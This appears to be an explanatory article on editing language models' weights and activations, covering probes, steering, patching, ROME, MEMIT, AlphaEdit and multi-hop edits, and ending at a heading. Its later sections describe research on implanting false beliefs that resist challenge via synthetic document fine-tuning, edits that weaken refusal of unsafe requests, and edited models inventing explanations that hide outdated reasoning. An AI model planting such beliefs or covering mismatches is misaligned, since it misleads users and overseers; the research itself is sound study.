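# Editing Stored Facts and Editing Process States in Language Models

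## What is a stored fact, what is a process state, and how is either one edited?

Representation editing techniques change what a language model represents by altering its weights or activations instead of rewording the prompt. Weights are the parameters set during training, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. The targets range from a landmark's location to the model's tendency to refuse requests.

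Yuan, Su and colleagues argued in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (May 2026) that such editing has a limit. They found that a simple detector could identify faulty step-by-step solutions from a model's activations, but changing those activations did not meaningfully improve the solutions. They concluded that an error signal is a readout of how well a computation is going, unlike a stored fact, which an edit can change.

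### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

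Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, always from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "France". The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in full; without the normalising steps, one layer does this to the vector h at a position:

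h ← h + attention output, then h ← h + MLP output

Each component adds to h rather than replacing it, so h is a running total, called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, or hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Anything one layer passes to a later one, such as a country's name or a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, must be carried in these vectors.

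The MLP itself consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function g between them:

MLP(h) = W₂ g(W₁h)

Many researchers read this as a key-value store. Each row of W₁ responds to some pattern in the residual stream, and the stronger the response, the more of a corresponding vector from W₂ the block adds back. For example, a pattern meaning "France" could cause the block to add a vector that favours "Paris".

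After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary contained only "Paris", with a score of 3, and "Lyon", with a score of 1, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%.

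Researchers can also apply the unembedding after each layer to see which tokens score highest at that point, a technique called the logit lens. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with 15 wordings of the capital-city prompt and 15 countries. At the last position, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, where an attention head had copied it to that position. The capital overtook it at layer 10. They compare the process to a function, get_capital(X), in which attention supplies X and a late MLP pushes the residual stream towards the answer.

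*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a somewhat different account of where the look-up happens, in which early MLPs build up information at the word "France" itself and later heads extract the capital from there. In both accounts, "Paris" must come from the weights, since the prompt does not contain it.

### Stored facts, intermediate values and process states

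A stored fact is an association in the model's weights that is available across prompts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares such associations to standing dispositions. The associations persist whether or not the model is processing anything about France, whereas an activation exists only during a particular run.

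Multiplying 12 by 34 involves stored facts, intermediate values and process states. The entries of the times table, such as 2 × 4 = 8, are stored facts. The partial product 12 × 4 = 48 is an intermediate value, which the computation produces for this one problem and adds to 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. If a zero drops out and 36 replaces 360, the computation is on course for a wrong answer, 84. Being on course for a wrong answer is a process state, a condition of the computation under way rather than one of the numbers in it. Confidence and the amount of effort a problem calls for are also process states.

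There is decent evidence that models contain the first two kinds. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. Given the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the model used 9 as an intermediate step to reach 27. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analysed a two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers without error. Its first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieves those needed for each digit of the answer.

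However, the steps a person would expect are not always there. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the logit lens showed the intermediate result of a calculation as the top-ranked token at some layer on 63.6% of 4,401 prompts. On the other prompts, the result may have been present in a form that the lens misses. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the carried 1 of school addition and warns that the models may have no such variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it replied that it had carried the 1.

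Many disputes about what can be edited come from confusing intermediate values with process states, which is easy to do because both are found in activations and both can predict a mistake. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the small model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and examined its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They could read off the first digit the model was about to output and also the first digit of the true sum, even when the model went on to get it wrong. They suspect that the second reading refines partial, noisy information rather than uncovering a clean copy of the right answer. Some of their error detectors compared the two digits and flagged a mistake when they differed. Another was a single classifier trained directly on whether the answer was right. Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate.

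A detector that compares two digits can work even if nothing in the model stands for "error", because the researcher supplies the comparison. Its success is therefore weak evidence for a quality signal, meaning activity that tracks how well the current computation is going. The difference between detecting an error and finding such a signal matters when someone tries an edit. If a researcher overwrites the stray 36 with 360, the model may well go on to output 408. That edit would repair an intermediate value, but it would not show whether the model had any internal signal of trouble, or what changing that signal alone would have done.

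These categories are working definitions, and some cases fit more than one. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the stored link between Dallas and Texas produced an active representation of Texas, an intermediate value that the model used to reach "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model output "Sacramento". The edit changed only what the stored link had produced in that run and left the link itself intact. A process state can also be an intermediate value. For example, a level of confidence would be both if later layers used it to choose between answering and declining. Beckmann raises a deeper doubt about a related distinction, between recalling stored information and combining features of the input. Any multiplication by a weight matrix can be read either way, and the choice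 may be only a matter of interpretation.

### Reading an activation

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. The commonest sort takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researcher collects activations with known labels, such as whether a solution was right or wrong, and fits the weights w and the offset b to them without changing the model. Some properties don't suit a weighted sum. Sun and colleagues found digits arranged around a circle in activation space, so a linear probe did poorly and one that measured an angle did well. A property is decodable if a probe can read it, but later layers may not use it.

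The usual measure of a probe that sorts cases into two classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose an error probe gives three wrong solutions the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct solutions 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct solution, the wrong one scores higher in all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and a high value does not mean that the scores are accurate as probabilities.

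### Changing an activation or a weight

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. A variant removes the part of h that lies along v. The most common choice of v is the difference-in-means direction, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes as an arrow between the centres of two clouds of points.

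Suppose activations had only two numbers. On two confident answers the activations are (5, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (4, 2). On two hesitant answers they are (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 1). If a new answer has the activation (2, 1), steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 2), among the confident cases, and steering with α = −1 moves it to (−1, 0).

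The same vector can serve as a probe. Multiplying each activation by v, number by number, and summing gives 18 and 10 for the confident answers and 5 and 3 for the hesitant ones, so the sums separate the two groups perfectly. This separation doesn't guarantee that the model's later layers respond to movement along v, and a large α can push the activation off-manifold, to values that no natural input produces.

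The results of steering also depend on the layer and strength used. In Hundia and colleagues' experiments, a full search took 110 steered runs for each behaviour, covering 22 layers at five strengths. Researchers have nonetheless applied steering widely, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) lists both factuality and uncertainty among steering's successful targets.

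Activation patching uses no averaged direction. It takes the activation at one layer and position in a source run and puts it in the matching place in a target run:

h′(target) = h(source)

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate activation patching with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower as the source and "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the target. The model normally completes the target with "Rome", but when they copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, it output "Paris". That activation was therefore sufficient, in this context, to produce the source's answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying in the opposite direction tests whether an activation is necessary. If putting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run destroys the answer "Paris", the activation it replaced was necessary for that answer. Researchers sometimes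 blend the two activations in chosen proportions instead of fully replacing one with the other, and Yuan and colleagues did both.

Weight editing changes the model itself. The researcher adds a correction Δ to one of its matrices:

W′ = W + Δ

For facts, the edited matrix is often W₂, the second matrix in an MLP, which supplies the vectors. ROME (Meng and colleagues) computes Δ so that the pattern for a given subject retrieves a new object. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as encoding one new triple without disturbing anything else the model has stored, and making it hold across rewordings of the question.

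A weight edit affects every later prompt until someone reverses it. Steering lasts only as long as the researcher keeps adding the vector, and a patch affects a single run. A process state exists only during a computation and isn't stored in the weights, so a weight edit could change it only by changing the weights that produce it. For a fact, either a weight edit or a patch can change the model's answer. The patch that made the model place the Colosseum in Paris didn't change its weights, so without the patch the model would answer "Rome" again on the next run.

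## How does an edit to a stored fact work, and how far does it reach?

The best-known method of editing a fact came from research into where models store facts. Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, depends on when it completes a factual sentence. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching in which the researcher damages the input and checks which activations can repair the answer. They then changed the weights that help produce those activations.

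### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. Little information about the subject survives, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
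3. In the restoration run, the researcher uses the noisy input again but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restoration at every layer and position shows which activations matter.

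Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output its answer there.

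At the subject's last token, most of the effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs over a run of layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers restored an early activation but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, the restored activation lost its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt. The subject's last token is not always the one that matters. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi".

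### The ROME edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes the matrix W₂, written here as W, in one MLP in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector k = g(W₁h) as a key and the MLP's output, v = Wk, as the value W returns for that key. To edit a fact, they need a key that stands for the subject, a value that produces the new answer, and a change to W that makes it return that value for that key.

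The key, k\*, is the average of the k vectors that appear at the last token of the subject's name when the model reads the name after each of 50 short random texts. Gradient descent then finds a value, v\*, that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that position. The search also penalises any change to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", to keep the model from treating the tower as some other kind of thing.

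What remains is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the matrix with the smallest squared error ‖WK − V‖². Any such matrix satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should also keep ‖W′K − V‖² as small as possible, but it must meet the condition W′k\* = v\* exactly. A vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers enforces the condition. Setting the derivative of ½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k\* − v\*) to zero gives

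W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

(W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition W′k\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. The researchers can compute it without knowing K or V because the formula requires only C, which they estimate from the keys that appear when the model processes Wikipedia text.

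The same formula predicts the side effects. For any other key q,

W′q = Wq + (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹q) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every other key therefore receives the same change, scaled according to how much that key overlaps with k\*, as measured through C.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first number in a value favour "Paris" and the second favour "Rome". Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let the keys be (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower, (0, 1) for the Colosseum and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre. The edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome by changing its value from (3, 0) to (0, 3), a change of (−3, 3).

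Suppose the sample of text contains the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum keys once each. C is then the identity matrix, and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). The Colosseum's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so its value doesn't change. The Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.6, so its value receives 0.6 of the change, which moves the Louvre to Rome as well. If the sample contains the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre instead, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which has no overlap with the Louvre's key. The Louvre's value then doesn't change, but the edit moves the Colosseum to Paris.

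| Key | Value before the edit | After, with the Colosseum in the sample | After, with the Louvre in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Colosseum (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.25, −1.25) |
| Louvre (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) | (1.8, 0.8) |

Real layers have thousands of dimensions but handle far more keys than that, so an edit nearly always changes the output for some other keys. Using C makes these changes smaller for keys that are common in the sample.

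To measure the side effects of edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. They edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of them, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts, but the true answer remained more likely on only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects.

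These results are good, but the test is lenient because it compares only two candidate answers and uses only short prompts. Meng and colleagues also report that each edit works in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Collapse after a single edit

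A single ROME edit can ruin the whole model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. In all three models it tested, some single ROME edits from CounterFact pushed perplexity above 1,000, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 1,000 equally likely tokens.

The cause was mostly in the code. The formula for Λ divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is safely positive as long as both copies of k\* are the same vector. According to *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), the official ROME code used two different kinds of key, and the first token of a text has abnormal activations. Together these can bring the denominator close to zero. If C is the identity and the two keys are (1, 0) and (0.001, 1), the denominator is 0.001 instead of 1, and the correction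 becomes a thousand times too large.

Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-2 XL with new examples. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by 50, and both the denominator and the size of the correction were off by three orders of magnitude. Edits about Sri Lanka, whose name takes up more than one token, and Germany, which came in the middle of its prompt, did not cause this damage.

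*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) each present a simple correction that prevents these failures. The version in *Rebuilding ROME* is called r-ROME. Collapse after one edit is therefore weak evidence about facts or how models store them. It mostly shows that an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to its target. *Rebuilding ROME* also reports that performance still declines as edits accumulate, which is a separate problem.

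### Editing thousands of facts

MEMIT, a successor to ROME from some of the same researchers, handles many facts at once and spreads the correction over several layers. Put the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the new values into V₁, and let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the gap that the edit has to close. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give MEMIT's correction for a series of edits as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

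K₀ holds keys for knowledge that should stay the same, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. Researchers estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The formula balances fitting the new facts against preserving everything else, and small errors in the preserved knowledge build up with each round of edits.

Fang and colleagues' method, AlphaEdit, removes the compromise. It multiplies the correction by a matrix P that deletes every direction the preserved keys occupy, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and the outputs for those keys stay exactly the same. In the example above, suppose that only the Louvre needs protecting. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to its key, so a correction that responds only to that direction can't affect the Louvre. It can still change the output for the Eiffel Tower, whose key partly points that way. But if the Colosseum needs protecting too, no free direction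 is left and the edit becomes impossible. Real models rarely have perfectly free directions, so AlphaEdit treats as free those in which the preserved keys hardly vary.

After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 89.5% of the time before editing and 67.9% after AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee does not rule out this drop, because it covers only the sampled keys in the edited layers, and a similar subject's key may not be among them.

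*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main scores, then tested the method on up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, as one might expect if the free directions run out. The method's advantage was also uneven on newer models, some of which arrange their weights differently. Many edits weakened general abilities and the tendency to refuse unsafe requests, and may also change how a model weighs evidence in its prompt.

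### Did locating the fact make the edit work?

Meng and colleagues offered the success of ROME as support for their account of where facts are stored. The average results fit this account, since edits generalised best in roughly the layers where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this was true of individual facts. If editing works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, an edit should succeed best at the layer where tracing finds that fact.

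They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer and tried a ROME edit at each of nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

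Tracing was almost useless for predicting how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The gain was tiny partly because there was little left to explain. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they also tested other tasks, using MEMIT and fine-tuning as well as ROME. They erased facts, strengthened them, and forced the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely copies the set-up of causal tracing. In these experiments the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had much more room to help, but it added at most 3.2 percentage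 points.

Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits an example from Benz and colleagues, who prompted GPT-2 XL with "Elon Musk was born in" and found no trace of South Africa among the ten top-scoring tokens until layer 39. After they edited the birthplace to Germany at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edit seems to have added a stronger signal for the new answer at an earlier layer, and the model did not process it the way it had processed the old one.

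On present evidence, it is therefore misleading to say that researchers can edit facts because they have located them. Causal tracing helped at a coarse level by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But it gives very little information about which layer to edit for a particular fact. Benz and colleagues also found that the layer it picked for the Eiffel Tower's location was 12, 16 or 20, depending on how they worded the sentence. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer held the fact beforehand. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could differ.

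### Questions that need more than one step

Editing a fact should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. For example, if Portugal's head of state is edited, the model should give the new name when asked who leads the country of which the football manager Fernando Santos is a citizen. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions require combining two to four facts, with each fact counted as a hop. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5% of the new facts when asked about them directly but answered only 12.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

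Zhao and colleagues traced this to the parts of the network that each kind of question uses. In GPT-2 Large, a smaller relative, they found that a two-hop question used components in the middle and late layers that its one-hop counterpart did not. An edit that targets only direct recall does not change those components. ROME's choice of key may also contribute to the problem. The question about Fernando Santos's country does not contain the word "Portugal", so the key that ROME tied to the new answer may never appear at the edited layer.

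More recent methods narrow the gap. CaKE fine-tunes the model on made-up multi-hop questions about the new fact. Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, first finds the connections that matter for a multi-hop question and then trains only the modules those connections belong to. Both do much better than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices throughout the model.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
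|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| MEMIT | 46.8% | 8.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| MCircKE with CaKE's questions | 77.4% | 49.4% |

MCircKE reached 59.3% on multi-hop questions with GPT-J, but it finds its connections by running a multi-hop question built from the original facts. CaKE trains on such questions directly. Both methods therefore require the person making the edit to anticipate the kind of reasoning that will rely on the edit.

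Weak models are also part of the problem. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found the same gap when the new fact was placed in the prompt without changing the weights, and the gap was larger in smaller models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so its score of 12.5% is a poor guide to what an edit would do in a current system.

### When the old answer returns

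An edited model can return to the old answer even on direct questions. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited Llama 3 8B and then put one of three kinds of text before the question: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to every question without added text, but returned to the old one in 72.5% of cases after the Wikipedia summary. With the same summary, it returned to the old answer in 55.0% of cases for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. The question prefix brought back the old answer in 34.5% of AlphaEdit cases.

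These rates probably overstate how often edits fail, since Xie and colleagues selected test cases that showed the problem. All three kinds of text also mention the old answer, so the model may partly be repeating a name it has just processed.

Their experiments on the model's activations suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They copied activations from a run with the misleading text into a run without it. Copying them near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to make the old answer more likely than the new one. MLP layers tended to lower the old answer's probability, while certain attention heads in later layers raised it. Some of these heads had output matrices that encoded the old answer, and intervening on the heads showed that they helped cause the reversal. The edit had changed one route to the answer and left another in place, as one would expect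 if edits override old facts without erasing them.

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to revert to the old fact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit can produce the right next token while the model's written reasoning still follows the outdated fact. Sometimes the model makes up a plausible explanation that hides the mismatch.

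*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in reasoning models that take images as well as text. The usual test, called teacher forcing, feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it would have predicted each one, so the model has no chance to reason. Several methods scored close to 100% on this test. When the models answered freely, and an edit counted as a success only if the reasoning relied on the new fact, some scores fell to 0%. In one case, the edit was meant to make the model identify a photograph of a Mexican university library as an Oxford college, but the model recognized the real building and rejected the edit.

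This is a harsh test, because a model that trusts a photograph over a false statement is not obviously malfunctioning. Clearer damage was also common. None of Vision-R1's answers kept the model's normal reasoning format after editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate set of weights. Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, avoids this by keeping new facts in a searchable library and training the model to use whatever it retrieves. It succeeded on 96.9% of the cases in which the picture contradicted the edit. CRANE doesn't change the weights for any particular fact, so this result is little evidence about whether a fact already in the weights can be rewritten.

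### The case that edits reach further than the tests show

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that the standard tests make editing look worse than it is. Those tests usually give the model an unfinished sentence and check whether the multi-hop answer comes next. People normally use language models in a chat, where the model can write out the steps. Each step is then a direct question, the kind edits handle best.

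Ye and colleagues applied the older methods to newer models and asked multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat format. Another model rated how well each reply agreed with the new fact, and they converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 6.4 unedited and 65.8 after a ROME edit. The edited model reasoned step by step in about 81% of the correct replies that they analysed. MEMIT scored higher on stronger models. Replies tended to score at either end of the scale. With ROME, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got zero.

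This is the best reply to the multi-hop results, and it shows that some of the failure came from old models and an unnatural test. But the reports of reasoning that slips back to outdated facts still stand, and almost a quarter of replies with no credit is a lot. The same experiments also show edits reaching too far. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different property of the edited subject, models edited with MEMIT gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in about 70–75% of cases. The models had in effect learned to produce that answer whenever the subject came up. ROME had the same problem in 51–67% of cases.

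Part of this comes from the learning rate. Most methods in this family search for the new vector in large steps, using a rate of 0.5 carried over from ROME and MEMIT. Ye and colleagues found that this pushes the vector off-manifold, to a length far outside the normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought it back into that range. With only this change, MEMIT did better on every measure than a more elaborate variant that other researchers had designed to stop it from overfitting.

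### Changing a fact by training on documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a different approach. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that take the new fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then train the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They were interested in belief depth, which they define as how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

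- generality, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly;
- robustness, or whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument;
- internal resemblance, or whether the model's activations for the fact look like those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some described events from around the end of the model's training data, and the model had little or no reason to doubt them. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

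Slocum and colleagues tested generality with questions that depended on the implanted fact but didn't ask about it directly. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, they had the model estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompts and the documents changed such answers in line with the false fact. AlphaEdit mostly did not, and it often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

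The researchers tested how robust the implanted facts were by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave way, while those trained on documents usually stood by it and sometimes argued back. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Blatant falsehoods held up less well; for example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

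To test whether a model represents implanted facts internally as it does true ones, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe classified all but the most blatant falsehoods as mostly true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Prompted facts passed this test even though the model abandoned them when challenged, so passing is not strong evidence that a fact is deeply implanted.

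They therefore made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes to pick out the false ones. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 topics and tested on the remaining one. These adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. The probes missed only the most plausible ones implanted through document training: all of those about events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five about events shortly before it. But a probe may detect a false fact even if the model doesn't treat it as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that style.

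A later variation was meant to reach the same depth without retraining the model for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents, each paired with a tagged statement of the fact it assumes, so that the model would learn to treat tagged facts in a prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandoned the facts more easily under repeated challenges than models trained on documents about a single fact.

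The comparison between AlphaEdit and document training is uneven. AlphaEdit requires each fact as a subject and an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut several paragraphs of background into single sentences. Document training used 40,000 documents per fact and wasn't confined to changing a few MLP matrices. We can't tell from the results which of these differences mattered. But every method was given the same 24 targets, and how deeply they were implanted depended heavily on the method. AlphaEdit's results alone might have suggested that false facts can only be implanted superficially. One method's failure to change something is therefore weak evidence that it can't be changed, whether it is a stored fact or a model's error signal.

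## How can one tell whether a model uses a representation or merely contains it?

Yuan and colleagues could detect faulty reasoning but could not correct it by editing activations. The model may never have used the representation their probe read, or the edits may have failed for some other reason. A network with only two hidden units is enough to show why these cases are hard to tell apart.

### Two correlated units

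Suppose a small network answers yes-or-no questions. Its hidden units, a and b, both equal 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The output layer does not use b. It computes the score 4a − 2 and applies the sigmoid function σ, which gives a probability of "yes" of 88% for the activation (1, 1) and 12% for (0, 0).

A probe can read the answer perfectly from either unit, with an AUROC of 1. Edits to a "no" input tell the two units apart:

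| Edit | Activation | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | −2 | 12% |
| Set a to 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Set b to 1 | (0, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| Add the difference in means, (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 88% |

A researcher who trained a probe on b and steered along its direction would see no change in the answer, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its representation of the answer. Another researcher who steered with the difference in means would change the answer, and might wrongly conclude that b helped produce it.

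Removing a representation can give a different result from adding it. Suppose the output instead depends on the larger of a and b. On a "yes" input, setting either unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 1. On a "no" input, setting either unit to 1 changes the answer. If the output depends on the smaller of the two, setting either unit to 0 on a "yes" input changes the answer, but setting only one to 1 on a "no" input does not. The output depends on both units in both networks, but one of the two tests does not detect this.

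### A ladder of evidence

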